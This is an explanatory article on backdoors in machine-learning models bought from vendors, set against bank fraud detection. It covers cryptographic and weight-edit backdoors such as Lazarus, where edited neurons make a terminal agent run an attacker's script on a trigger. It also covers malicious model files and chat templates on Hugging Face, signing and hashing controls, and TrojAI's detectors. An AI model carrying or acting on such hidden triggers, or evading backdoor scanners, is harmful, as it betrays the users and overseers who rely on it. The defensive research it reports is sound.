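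The black-box proof assumes that the auditor has no doctored inputs. Once thieves use the backdoor, the frauds that customers report may include some doctored payments. If the bank changed the amount of one by a penny and scored it again, the signature would no longer be valid and the score might jump from 0.002 to 0.9. An attacker can make this less likely with error-correcting codes, which let a signature survive small changes, but the codes take up even more space in the payment.

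### Verified training and trusted random numbers

If a buyer cannot tell by inspection whether a model has a backdoor, they can try to prevent one from being planted or make it useless once planted. Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to do this.

One defense is to verify the training. Cryptographic methods let a company prove that it ran a given program on given data, and the customer can check the proof without repeating the work. Such a proof would rule out a signature check that wasn't part of the agreed program. It would not rule out the backdoor in the random features, because the trainer of that model ran the right program on the right data and tampered only with the random numbers the program used.

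The random numbers must therefore be trustworthy too. The bank could supply them, the vendor could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training. More seriously, the method suits a customer who needs only computing power and can specify everything else. A bank usually buys a fraud model for the vendor's data, features and experience. A proof of correct computation cannot show that any of these are sound, so a vendor could prove that it had trained its model correctly even if the data were poisoned.

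Retraining the finished model usually leaves the signature checker unchanged, because its output is "no valid signature" for every example the bank can supply, so there is nothing to correct. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how an attacker can protect a whole neural network from retraining by combining three copies and taking their majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote. The usual training method adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the result. Here the effect is zero, so the weights stay the same. A bank would have good reason to be suspicious of a network that never changed however long it was retrained. The 2022 paper left open whether the random-feature backdoors can survive retraining.

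### Adding noise to the input

Another defence relies on these backdoors needing precise changes. The bank scores many copies of a payment, each with small random changes, and takes the average score. If a doctored payment is very close to the original, its copies overlap heavily with the original's copies, so the two averages must be similar.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for models with outputs between −1 and 1. If σ is the typical size of the noise in each field, the averaged outputs for two inputs can differ by at most

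(3.84 / σ) × the distance between the inputs.

With σ = 10, a backdoor that moves the input by a distance of 1 can change the output by at most 0.38. If it moves the input by 10, the limit is 3.84, which is larger than the range of outputs and so gives no protection. The bank therefore needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows σ can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

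More noise also makes the model less accurate. The proof limits the extra error to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of fields and L is the most the true answer changes per unit of distance. With 30 fields, σ = 10 and L = 0.001, the average error could grow by up to about 0.11. The proof assumes evenly spread inputs, but a bank can measure the loss of accuracy on its own data. For fraud, the true answer may change abruptly, for example when a payment comes from a new device. It is also unclear what a small random change to a merchant type would be.

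In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) also object that a dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Suppose the vendor wants one accomplice's payments to pass and makes the model approve everything that resembles them. All the noisy copies then fall inside the corrupted area, so their average is as wrong as the original score. This does not contradict the earlier proof, which guarantees that similar payments get similar scores but not that any particular score is right.

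### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper proposes querying the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. In its example, a tax authority buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The seller charges tax evaders for a tiny edit, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", that makes the model accept a false return. Goldwasser and colleagues compare their remedy to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

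The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, returning to 0 after 99, and is wrong 15% of the time. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks the program for 17 + 40 and 25 − 40. The correct answers are 57 and 85, and adding those gives 42. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer therefore gives the correct total almost every time, even if the user doesn't know which sums the program gets wrong.

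If a model's correct outputs are close to a linear function, the defender can estimate the correct score for a suspicious input without using the model's own score for it. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input. Suppose they are 6 and 8 units away, on the same side of it, and the model scores them 0.50 and 0.60. The score rises by 0.05 per unit, so the suspicious input should score 0.50 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.20. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the estimates. Each point looks like an ordinary random input, so the attacker cannot have corrupted the scores for most of them without making the model visibly inaccurate.

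This works without access to the model's internals, and the only labelled data it needs is what the defender uses to check accuracy. But it magnifies small errors. If the score at the second point had been 0.61, the estimate would have fallen to 0.17, an error three times as large. The problem grows with the number of fields, n. To keep the final error to at most δ, the basic version of the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. With 30 fields and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.00017, far more precise than any fraud score. A refined version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true labels is harmless. Another version handles curved (polynomial) relationships, but its errors grow much faster.

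The paper's other method produces a complete clean model. It works when the true answer depends on a limited number of patterns in yes-or-no fields, each with a noticeable effect, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their effects on trusted data. The attacker therefore has practically no influence on the final model.

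Whatever kind of model the vendor has built, the proofs for both methods require the true answers to follow one of these simple forms and the inputs to be evenly spread over their range. Payments cluster around common amounts and merchants, and nobody has shown that fraud follows such a simple rule. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy, which is a poor guide to how many frauds a cleaned model would catch. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and note that a defender with enough labelled data can always discard the suspect model and train a new one, so their methods are worth using only where they take far fewer resources than retraining.

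## Model files altered after training, and what hashes and signatures catch

Even if a vendor trains a model honestly, an attacker can tamper with the file before the bank loads it. They can add code that runs when the file opens, add logic to the model's structure, or change the weights to create a backdoor. Hashes and signatures reveal any of these changes made after the vendor signs the model, but not those made earlier.

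### Files that run code when they open

Many Python programs save trained models with pickle, a format in which the file can contain instructions for rebuilding the model. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* explains that an attacker can add commands that the computer runs when it loads the file. The model's scores may still be good, but the commands endanger the computer, which at a bank might have access to customer records or passwords.

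In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. According to *nullifAI*, an incident record from the open-source software foundation CNCF, the files opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the computer. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reports that security scans had cleared one of the models. The files were broken, but Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so malicious ones near the start can run before Python reaches the fault. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them, and developers improved the scanner.

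The files that come with a model can also contain malicious code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security firm JFrog found that November. A fake language model's settings file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python code. If the user had allowed the software to run code supplied with the model, the attacker's code ran before the software read any weights. A second fake had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that data from a real victim had reached the attacker.

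Such files are rare. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, cite a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,500. A bank that buys from an established vendor probably faces a lower risk than someone who downloads models from strangers, but the vendor's developers may download such models themselves.

### Logic added to the structure

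A neural network's file usually comes with a description of the operations that the software performs and their order. An attacker can add an operation without changing any weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* adds a signature checker this way. In a fraud model, the added operation could be a single comparison that replaces the score with 0.002 when certain fields have certain values. Like the signature checker, it would survive retraining.

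A neural network's structure is easier to review than its weights because it may have millions of weights but only a few hundred operations. A reviewer can compare the operations with the design the vendor says it used. Gradient-boosted trees are harder to check this way because they consist entirely of comparisons, so an extra tree would look much like the others.

Attackers have also added logic to a part of the file outside the network. Language models often come with a chat template, a short script that formats each prompt before the model processes it. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total.

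In two of these models, the attacker had put a Windows remote-control program at the end of the file, after the weights, in a section that the software that runs such models does not read. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a new chat template on 26 November made the models begin every reply with a command to unpack and run that program. The other three models output instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed the trigger phrase "What is".

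### Lazarus

Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos announced Lazarus, a way to plant a backdoor in a language model's weights without retraining it, in the Microsoft Research blog post *Lazare, veni foras* (10 November 2026). Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report the measurements in a paper with the same title.

TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes one demonstration. Papailiopoulos edited ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that types commands into a computer, and asked it to repair a server program. The model behaved normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a command to download and run an external script.

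A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In the model's last layer, thousands of neurons each add something to the evidence for the next token:

contribution = silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d, where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is a list of numbers representing the text so far, and g, u and d are the neuron's weights. The first factor is a gate. If g · h is −8, the gate's value is about −0.003 and the neuron adds almost nothing. If g · h is 8, the value is about 8 and the neuron can have a large effect. Some neurons contribute so little on ordinary text that removing them would barely affect the model's output. Lazarus rewrites a few of these to respond to the trigger, and each one then forces the model to write one token of the attacker's command.

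In the main tests, Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer. They needed only 23 example sessions to fit the edit, seven of them with the trigger. The edited model produced the full command in at least 98.8% of roughly 1,000 triggered test sessions, and in none of the more than 2,000 ordinary ones. Zero in 2,100 is compatible with a true accidental activation rate of up to about 0.14%, or one in 700 sessions.

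The attack was less reliable on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where it worked 51% of the time with 23 examples and 84% with 2,393. The edited versions of that model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A buyer who ran only standard benchmarks would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

Most of these success rates come from replaying recorded sessions and checking whether the model predicted a harmless test command. Zeng and colleagues say that tests with agents acting freely would help show whether the results apply to complete attacks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Attackers would need permission to change the stored weights, which they could get through a stolen account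 or by breaking into the vendor's storage.

They might not need much expertise, though. In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, found the central idea on its own after researchers set it to work on the problem.

### Security tools built on downloaded models

Lazarus does not apply directly to gradient-boosted trees, which have no neurons, but a branch that ordinary payments never reach would give an attacker a similar opportunity. Security software built on a downloaded language model, such as a tool that sorts alerts or decides whether an email is dangerous, is the more immediate concern. Vendors often start from a compressed or retrained copy published by a third party, and anyone who handled that copy could have edited it.

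Such tools read text that attackers write, so an intruder can put the trigger in a file name or the wording of an email without any access to the tool. Zeng and colleagues found that triggers the eight-billion-parameter model encountered during a task, for example in a program's output, worked as well as triggers in the user's request. A verdict such as "benign" may be only one or two tokens long, so changing it might take fewer neurons than writing a command, but this is a guess because the researchers tested only commands.

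The attacker also has to know which answer format the surrounding software accepts. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit to 15 command formats, and it produced the exact command 26% of the time in one agent and 75% in another. In a third agent, whose format they had left out of the training, it succeeded 40% of the time. A vendor's private format would therefore make the attack harder but would not reliably prevent it.

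If the tool can also run commands, its permissions determine how much damage the backdoor can do. A short command can download a much longer program, so the number of edited neurons does not really limit the harm. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and production systems out of the model's reach, recording what it does, and requiring a person to approve important actions. These measures limit the damage even if nobody finds the backdoor.

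### One delivery and six controls

Most controls for model files come from ordinary software. Suppose a vendor finishes training a fraud model on Monday, signs and publishes it on Wednesday, and the bank installs it on Friday. Before the bank installs it, somebody edits a few of the model's trees so that a trigger lowers the score. The table compares an edit by an employee on Tuesday, before signing, with an edit by a thief who breaks into the download server on Thursday, after signing.

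| Control | Employee's edit on Tuesday | Thief's edit on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, a number computed from every byte of the file | Matches | Does not match, if the bank got the right hash from somewhere the thief could not change |
| Signature, which links the hash to the vendor's secret key | Valid, because the vendor signed the edited model | Invalid, unless the thief also has the key |
| File format that holds only data | No code runs on loading, but the edited trees load normally | The same |
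| File scanner | Finds no malicious code, because there is none | The same |
| Bill of materials, a list of what went into the model | Does not mention the edit | Does not mention the edit |
| Comparison with an earlier copy | Shows the changed trees, if somebody kept Monday's copy | Shows the changed trees, if somebody kept Monday's or Wednesday's copy |

### Hashes

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one number in one tree of a model would alter the model's hash just as completely. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

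The comparison is reliable only if the bank has the vendor's original hash. If the vendor publishes the hash on the same page as the file, an attacker who controls that page can replace both. The vendor should therefore send the hash separately, for example in the release documents. The bank should also recheck the file's hash whenever it loads the model, because an attacker could later alter the file on the bank's own servers.

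A hash check only catches changes made after the bank records the hash, as the infected chat models show. A company that approved a copy before 26 November and required the same hash afterwards would have rejected the new template. But its approved copy already contained the remote-control program, and that copy would have passed the check.

A hash can also fail to match when nobody has tampered with the file. If a vendor compresses a public model or converts it to another format, the new file has a different hash. The bank then has to check the original and find out how the vendor changed it. If the scoring service runs on the vendor's servers, the bank has no file to hash.

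### Signatures and the signer's identity

To sign a model, the vendor calculates the model's hash and signs the hash with a secret key. This is the same kind of digital signature as in Snoogle's loan backdoor, except that here the bank checks it, using the vendor's public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, supports a project for signing models in this way. The project's software can use Sigstore, an open-source signing service that links a signature to an identity, such as an email account or an automated build system, and records it in a public log. The vendor doesn't have to guard one key for years, and it can search the log for signatures that others have made in its name. For a model with several files, the signature covers a list of all their hashes, so replacing any file makes the check fail.

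The signer's identity matters because attackers imitate well-known publishers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious imitation of a model that OpenAI had released in April. The fake, which had a similar name and nearly the same description, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number. A hash from the fake's own page would have matched the downloaded files, but users who required a signature from OpenAI would have detected the fake.

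Verma and Patel report that publishers rarely sign models, that users rarely enforce hash checks, and that signatures do not always cover the weights or the software a model depends on. For a fraud model, the signature should also cover the feature code, the threshold, any list of exceptions and any table of examples that the model reads, since all of these affect its decisions.

Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of a model's origins and later training, but they point out that these records show who signed a file and whether it has changed, not whether it is safe. The malicious SolarWinds updates, for example, had valid signatures because the intruders added their code before the company signed the updates.

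### Safer formats and file scanners

Loading a model from a format that holds only data doesn't run any code from the file. Safetensors, a common format for neural networks, stores the weights and their names but no commands. XGBoost and LightGBM can also save their trees as plain data, so a bank has little reason to accept a pickle file from a fraud-model vendor. If the vendor also needs to supply code, for example to calculate features, the bank can review it separately and run it on an isolated machine first.

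Weights stored in a safe format can still encode a backdoor. Lazarus changes only the weight values, so a backdoored model would load from a safetensors file without any sign of trouble.

File scanners look for known malware, suspicious commands and software with known flaws. They are worth using, although the broken pickles and the model with no weights both got past one. Buyers should also check what a vendor means by "backdoor". HiddenLayer, whose scanner checks models in Microsoft's catalogue, lists "backdoor detection" as a feature and gives arbitrary code execution and network calls as examples. A fraud model that only gives a low score to payments with a trigger would do neither. The scanner also analyses a model's layers and weights for signs of tampering, which is closer to what a bank would need.

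Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first defence against code hidden in model files, and treats behaviour hidden in the weights as a separate, subtler problem. Scanners for hidden behaviour exist, and the US programme TrojAI spent years testing them.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials for AI records where a model came from. According to Verma and Patel, the existing SPDX standard covers the model's name, version and authors, the datasets and their origin, and the software it depends on. They propose adding hashes of the weights, a history of later training and the results of tests for triggers.

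The list is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If researchers found a backdoor in a public base model, a bank with complete lists could quickly look up which of its products used that model. Without the lists, it would have to ask every vendor.

The vendor's own training may not have removed such a backdoor. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes experiments by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo on a backdoor triggered by input length. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on clean data for an unrelated task. A vendor could sign a product containing such a backdoor in good faith, and its hash, signature and bill of materials would all be correct.

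### Comparing a model with its original

A Lazarus backdoor is much easier to find for someone who has both the original and edited weights, because Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, while ordinary retraining makes small changes to many weights. Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to detect the edits without the original. Their best detector caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 9.7%. With so few clean models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. At 9.7%, a company that scanned 1,000 downloaded models, one of them edited, would get about 97 false alarms.

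The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect the files directly. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but reached no decision on nearly all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% and wrongly cleared 47 of the 114 edited models. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software firm Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it.

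Comparing versions is less useful for gradient-boosted trees. A vendor that retrains a fraud model normally rebuilds all the trees, so nearly everything differs between versions and a few malicious trees would not stand out. The bank can still compare two copies of the same release, which should be identical. To investigate an edit made before signing, it would need the vendor's copy from the end of training, or the data, code, settings and random seeds required to rebuild the model.

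## TrojAI: a US programme to detect backdoors in finished models

A buyer often has neither a model's training data nor an earlier copy to compare it with. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up the TrojAI programme to find out whether such a buyer can still detect a backdoor. Its research teams could often do so, provided they had practised on dozens of similar models. They did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of model, and nobody found a way to be sure of removing a backdoor completely.

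IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, and work began in 2020. In 2022 the agency extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. According to the January 2026 final report by Reese and colleagues, the teams concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from vendors or public websites and see little of the training. Searching training data for poisoned examples was therefore mostly outside the programme.

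### Hidden tests at NIST

IARPA paid several teams of university and company researchers to write detectors, which are programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the detectors. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

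The work took place in rounds, each devoted to one task, such as recognising traffic signs or detecting malicious PDFs. NIST usually divided a round's models into three sets. It published the first so that teams could build their detectors, and kept the second on its own computers for testing them. Teams uploaded their detectors to NIST, which ran them on a virtual machine with no network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams with access to the test models could have examined them by hand, and IARPA wanted tools that worked automatically.

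Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might gradually have tuned their detectors to the hidden models. NIST kept the third set to check for this. In one image round that the testers examined closely, detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but about equally well on both hidden sets.

The programme's main measure became AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives two backdoored models 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, so the detector's AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

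NIST had first used a stricter measure, cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers "50%" scores 0.69, while one that gives a wrong answer 99% probability scores 4.6 on that model. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities to avoid these penalties that NIST switched to AUC. But a buyer judging a single model needs a reliable probability, which a good AUC does not guarantee.

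### Weight analysis

One of the two main detection methods was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. The team first collects clean and backdoored reference models that do the same job as the suspect model. For each layer of each model, it computes summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weights, their spread, and the singular values, which describe the structure of a table of weights. It then trains a classifier, often gradient-boosted trees, to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones using these figures. Finally, it applies the classifier to the same figures from the suspect model.

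The reference models are necessary because no weight is suspicious in itself. An average weight of 0.03 in the fourth layer might be normal for one design and very odd for another, and the only way to tell is to compare it with other models of the same kind. The best reference is the exact model the attacker started from, since the detector can subtract its weights and examine the difference. NIST made this harder by training models from scratch wherever it could, each from different random starting weights.

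Random starts also make networks hard to compare, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary and two networks can do the same calculation with their weights in different places. To address this, one team sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing them. This raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a set of networks that classify handwritten digits. But sorting discards the weights' positions, and it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for some networks that had all started from the same pre-trained model.

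Weight analysis is fast once the classifier has been trained. In the three malware rounds for which Reese and colleagues give times, one team's detector took 9 to 12 minutes to examine all the models. Weight analysis becomes less reliable as networks grow, because a large network has many weights that its task hardly needs, and an attacker can spread a backdoor over thousands of them in changes too small to stand out. A small network has fewer spare weights, so each change has to be larger. Large networks also produce more summary figures, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn which figures matter. The worst case for the defender is a very large network used for a simple task, such as an enormous neural network that a vendor sells for analysing an ordinary table of payments.

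### Trigger inversion

The other main method, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. An early and influential example is Neural Cleanse, which researchers designed for image classifiers. It takes a set of clean images and one possible target class, and looks for a small change that moves all the images into that class. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p,

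where x is the original image, p is the pattern to add, and m says how strongly to apply the pattern to each pixel, from 0 (leave the pixel alone) to 1 (replace it). The search starts with random values for m and p. At each step, it calculates how a tiny change in each value would affect the model's answer, then adjusts m and p to make the target class more likely and the altered area smaller. It repeats the search for every class.

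Suppose a traffic-sign model has ten classes. For nine of them, the smallest patch that makes the model assign other signs to that class covers about 100 pixels, because it has to cover most of the sign. For "speed limit", 12 pixels are enough, which suggests that somebody trained the model to treat a small mark as a speed-limit sign. A buyer can test the reconstructed patch on new images and show it to the vendor as evidence, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor.

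The TrojAI teams made this search faster and extended it to other kinds of data. Neural Cleanse finishes the search for one class before starting the next. K-Arm instead gives each class a few steps, then devotes most of its time to classes whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. In object detection, where a model finds and labels several objects in one picture, older scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, far over the ten-minute limit. A new method, ODSCAN, took a few minutes.

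Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially on the larger models of the later rounds. But it assumes a small trigger that looks much the same every time. A colour filter over a whole image breaks that assumption, and so does a trigger whose values vary from row to row, as in some of the attacks on tables. The search also relies on tiny adjustments to the trigger having small, measurable effects on the model's output. In gradient-boosted trees, changing an amount by a penny usually has no effect unless the amount crosses a branch point, so a bank with a tree model would need a search that tries out whole values. The comparison between classes also fails for any model with only two classes.

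### PDFs, Android apps and botnets

TrojAI came closest to threat scoring in its rounds on security models. For the PDF, Android and botnet rounds, the testers borrowed the clean-label method from the malware poisoning experiments.

The PDF round, in December 2022, used 9,000 harmless and 10,982 malicious files from the public Contagio collection. Software turned each file into 135 measurements, such as the number of pages and of embedded scripts. The models were small networks with two to seven layers. Each trigger changed between three and 30 of the most influential measurements to values that were either very common or very rare in the data. The testers kept a poisoned example only if their software confirmed that a real PDF could have those measurements.

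The Android round followed in November 2023. Its data came from the Drebin collection, which describes 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps from 2010 to 2012 using 525,000 yes-or-no features. The testers used a reduced set of these features, which was enough for a simple network to reach 99% accuracy. Triggers could change only the part of an app that lists the permissions and hardware it requests, because a developer can easily add entries there without breaking the app.

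While preparing this round, the testers tried existing detection methods to see how difficult it would be. The best one reached an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 on triggers made by combined selection, in which the chosen values also occur together in real harmless files. If each of the three trigger types made up a third of the backdoored models, the method must have averaged about 0.995 on the other two. An attacker who knew this would choose combined selection, so the AUC relevant to the buyer would be close to 0.62.

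The botnet round, in February 2024, used recorded network traffic. A botnet is a group of infected computers that take orders from a criminal's server, and the models had to distinguish those orders from ordinary traffic such as Gmail and Skype. The models used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, two standard designs for image recognition, and read the first 784 bytes of each connection as a 28 by 28 greyscale image. The trigger could change only the content of the packets, so that the addressing information stayed valid. A month later the testers produced a second version with random network addresses, because the first models might have learned to recognise particular computers.

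| | PDF files | Android apps | Botnet traffic, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models given to the teams | 120 | 120 | 48 |
| Average size of a model | 0.17 MB | 8 MB | 61 MB |
| AUC of one team's weight analysis | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Cross-entropy of the same detector | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| AUC of another method | 0.99, from how strongly each feature affects the result | 0.99, listed under trigger inversion | 0.71, listed under trigger inversion |

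The Android detectors did much better than the method the testers had tried first. If the final test had the same equal mix of triggers, an overall AUC of 0.99 would mean at least 0.97 on the hardest type. But the choice of method made a big difference even on easy tasks. Another team analysed the weights of the PDF models using a few hand-picked summaries and reached an AUC of only 0.67. When the team used a neural network to analyse the raw weights, the AUC rose to 0.80.

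The botnet scores are poor. An AUC of 0.72 means the detector ranked more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly, and its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering "50%" every time. One possible reason is that the models were about seven times as large as the Android models. Another is that the teams had fewer than half as many examples to learn from. The results don't show which mattered more.

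A fourth round, in August 2024, used models that identify the packer used on a Windows program from the file's raw bytes. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, and malware authors use packers to hide what a file contains. As the trigger, the testers added a new section of arbitrary bytes to a file, which made a backdoored model more likely to classify the file as packed with UPX, a common packer, regardless of the actual packer. The testers trained 1,044 models and kept 924 of them hidden.

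All four rounds used neural networks, so they are weak evidence about gradient-boosted trees. About half of the models in the test sets had backdoors, which is also unlike a buyer's situation. Where backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms are likely to be false, as with the scans for Lazarus edits.

### Detectors that fail on the next task

A detector that did well in one round often did badly in another, even when the tasks seemed similar. One team's weight analysis reached an AUC of 0.96 on object-detection models in August 2022. It reached only 0.52, little better than guessing, on those from February 2023, which used more varied designs and training data. ODSCAN, another detector, still reached 0.93 on the February models. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from images to text or network traffic.

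The testers also studied which properties of a model made the detectors less reliable. Many detectors still worked well with a new network design or a new source of data, but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as how long the developer had trained the model. A vendor could change these settings for good reasons and unknowingly make a detector unreliable. Using several detectors helped. In one image round, combining 17 detectors from three teams worked better than combining the detectors of any single team.

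Backdoors that work only some of the time were another difficulty. NIST normally included a backdoored model only if its trigger worked very reliably, but a card thief with hundreds of stolen numbers might be content with a trigger that works one time in three. The testers therefore ran existing detectors on models that had failed this requirement. For models that answer questions about a text, the detectors' AUC usually fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, four detectors had previously scored a perfect 1.0. When they were tested on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the worst of the four did roughly as well as guessing. Only 12 models met the conditions for this second experiment.

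The high scores do not conflict with the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, because the testers mostly planted backdoors by poisoning data and did not try to hide them with cryptography.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some may have come from unplanned weaknesses like the one in Cylance's antivirus. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" in their summary. An example is a model that has learned to treat any animal on grass as a cow.

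To see how much these weaknesses affected the detectors' results, the testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had got wrong. In most of the rounds they examined, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. Many had undergone stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. This training may therefore make a clean model look backdoored, although the pattern did not appear in every round.

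The testers then tried to create triggers for traffic-sign models by optimising small patches. These patches could fool many clean models to some extent, but they were generally less reliable than planted triggers, which worked nearly every time. The most effective small patches were found on models with backdoors. When such a patch worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign the attacker had targeted, it produced the attacker's chosen answer in 73% of cases, so the search had in effect rediscovered the planted trigger.

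In another experiment, researchers looked for shortcuts without adding anything to the input. They trained a network to name the kind of place shown in a satellite image, then compared its error rates under different conditions. For military facilities, the error rate was significantly different in images taken between eight and nine in the morning. A bank could compare its model's error rates on frauds across different hours, merchants and amounts. This might show which kinds of fraud the model tends to miss, though it would not reveal a rare trigger.

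A detector cannot reliably tell a natural weakness from a planted one, so an alarm is a good reason to test the model further but poor grounds for accusing the vendor.

### Removing a backdoor after finding it

Throwing away a model is expensive, so in its last years TrojAI also tested ways to repair one. Its measure, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removed by the share of accuracy that survived:

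fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%. The first factor is (0.95 − 0.19) / 0.95 = 0.8, the second is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9, and fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Even a perfect repair of a fraud model would score below 1. If the model has 80% recall and the trigger always worked before the repair, the repaired model would still miss 20% of the triggered frauds, so its fidelity could be at most 0.8. A bank using the formula should first subtract these ordinary misses and replace accuracy with recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

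The best-performing method for image models compares the network's internal values for a new image with its values for 300 reference images, then corrects the new image's values before the network gives its answer. Reese and colleagues report its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. A simple method that deletes suspicious weights reached 0.52. The best-performing method was trained on 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them backdoored, and few buyers could obtain such a set. It also leaves the backdoor in the model, so it works only while the correction runs alongside the model.

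Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after the repair. The 0.52 overstates how well the method worked, because the programme set the first factor to 1 for clean models, so leaving a clean model unchanged earned the full score. The leaderboard's averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, so a method that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

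Another repair method, Selective Amnesia, trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the task using a small set of correctly labelled examples. The user does not need to know the trigger. However, a bank's small set of payments might contain very few frauds, and the retrained model could be worse at catching rare kinds of fraud.

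Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. A repair may only weaken the backdoor, and the buyer cannot be certain that it is gone. If the model had no backdoor, the repair may have made it less accurate with no benefit.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Two TrojAI teams achieved a perfect AUC on a set of language models in 2024, partly because NIST had planted backdoors in which each trigger produced a fixed text, and the models had memorised both. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". When the testers gave the model only the first word, it supplied the other two. A detector could therefore start from each possible word and look for a continuation to which the model assigned unusually high probability. For a later round, NIST made the behaviour less predictable. Those models answered the user's question properly,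 then drifted into an advertisement for a fictional product, with different wording each time.

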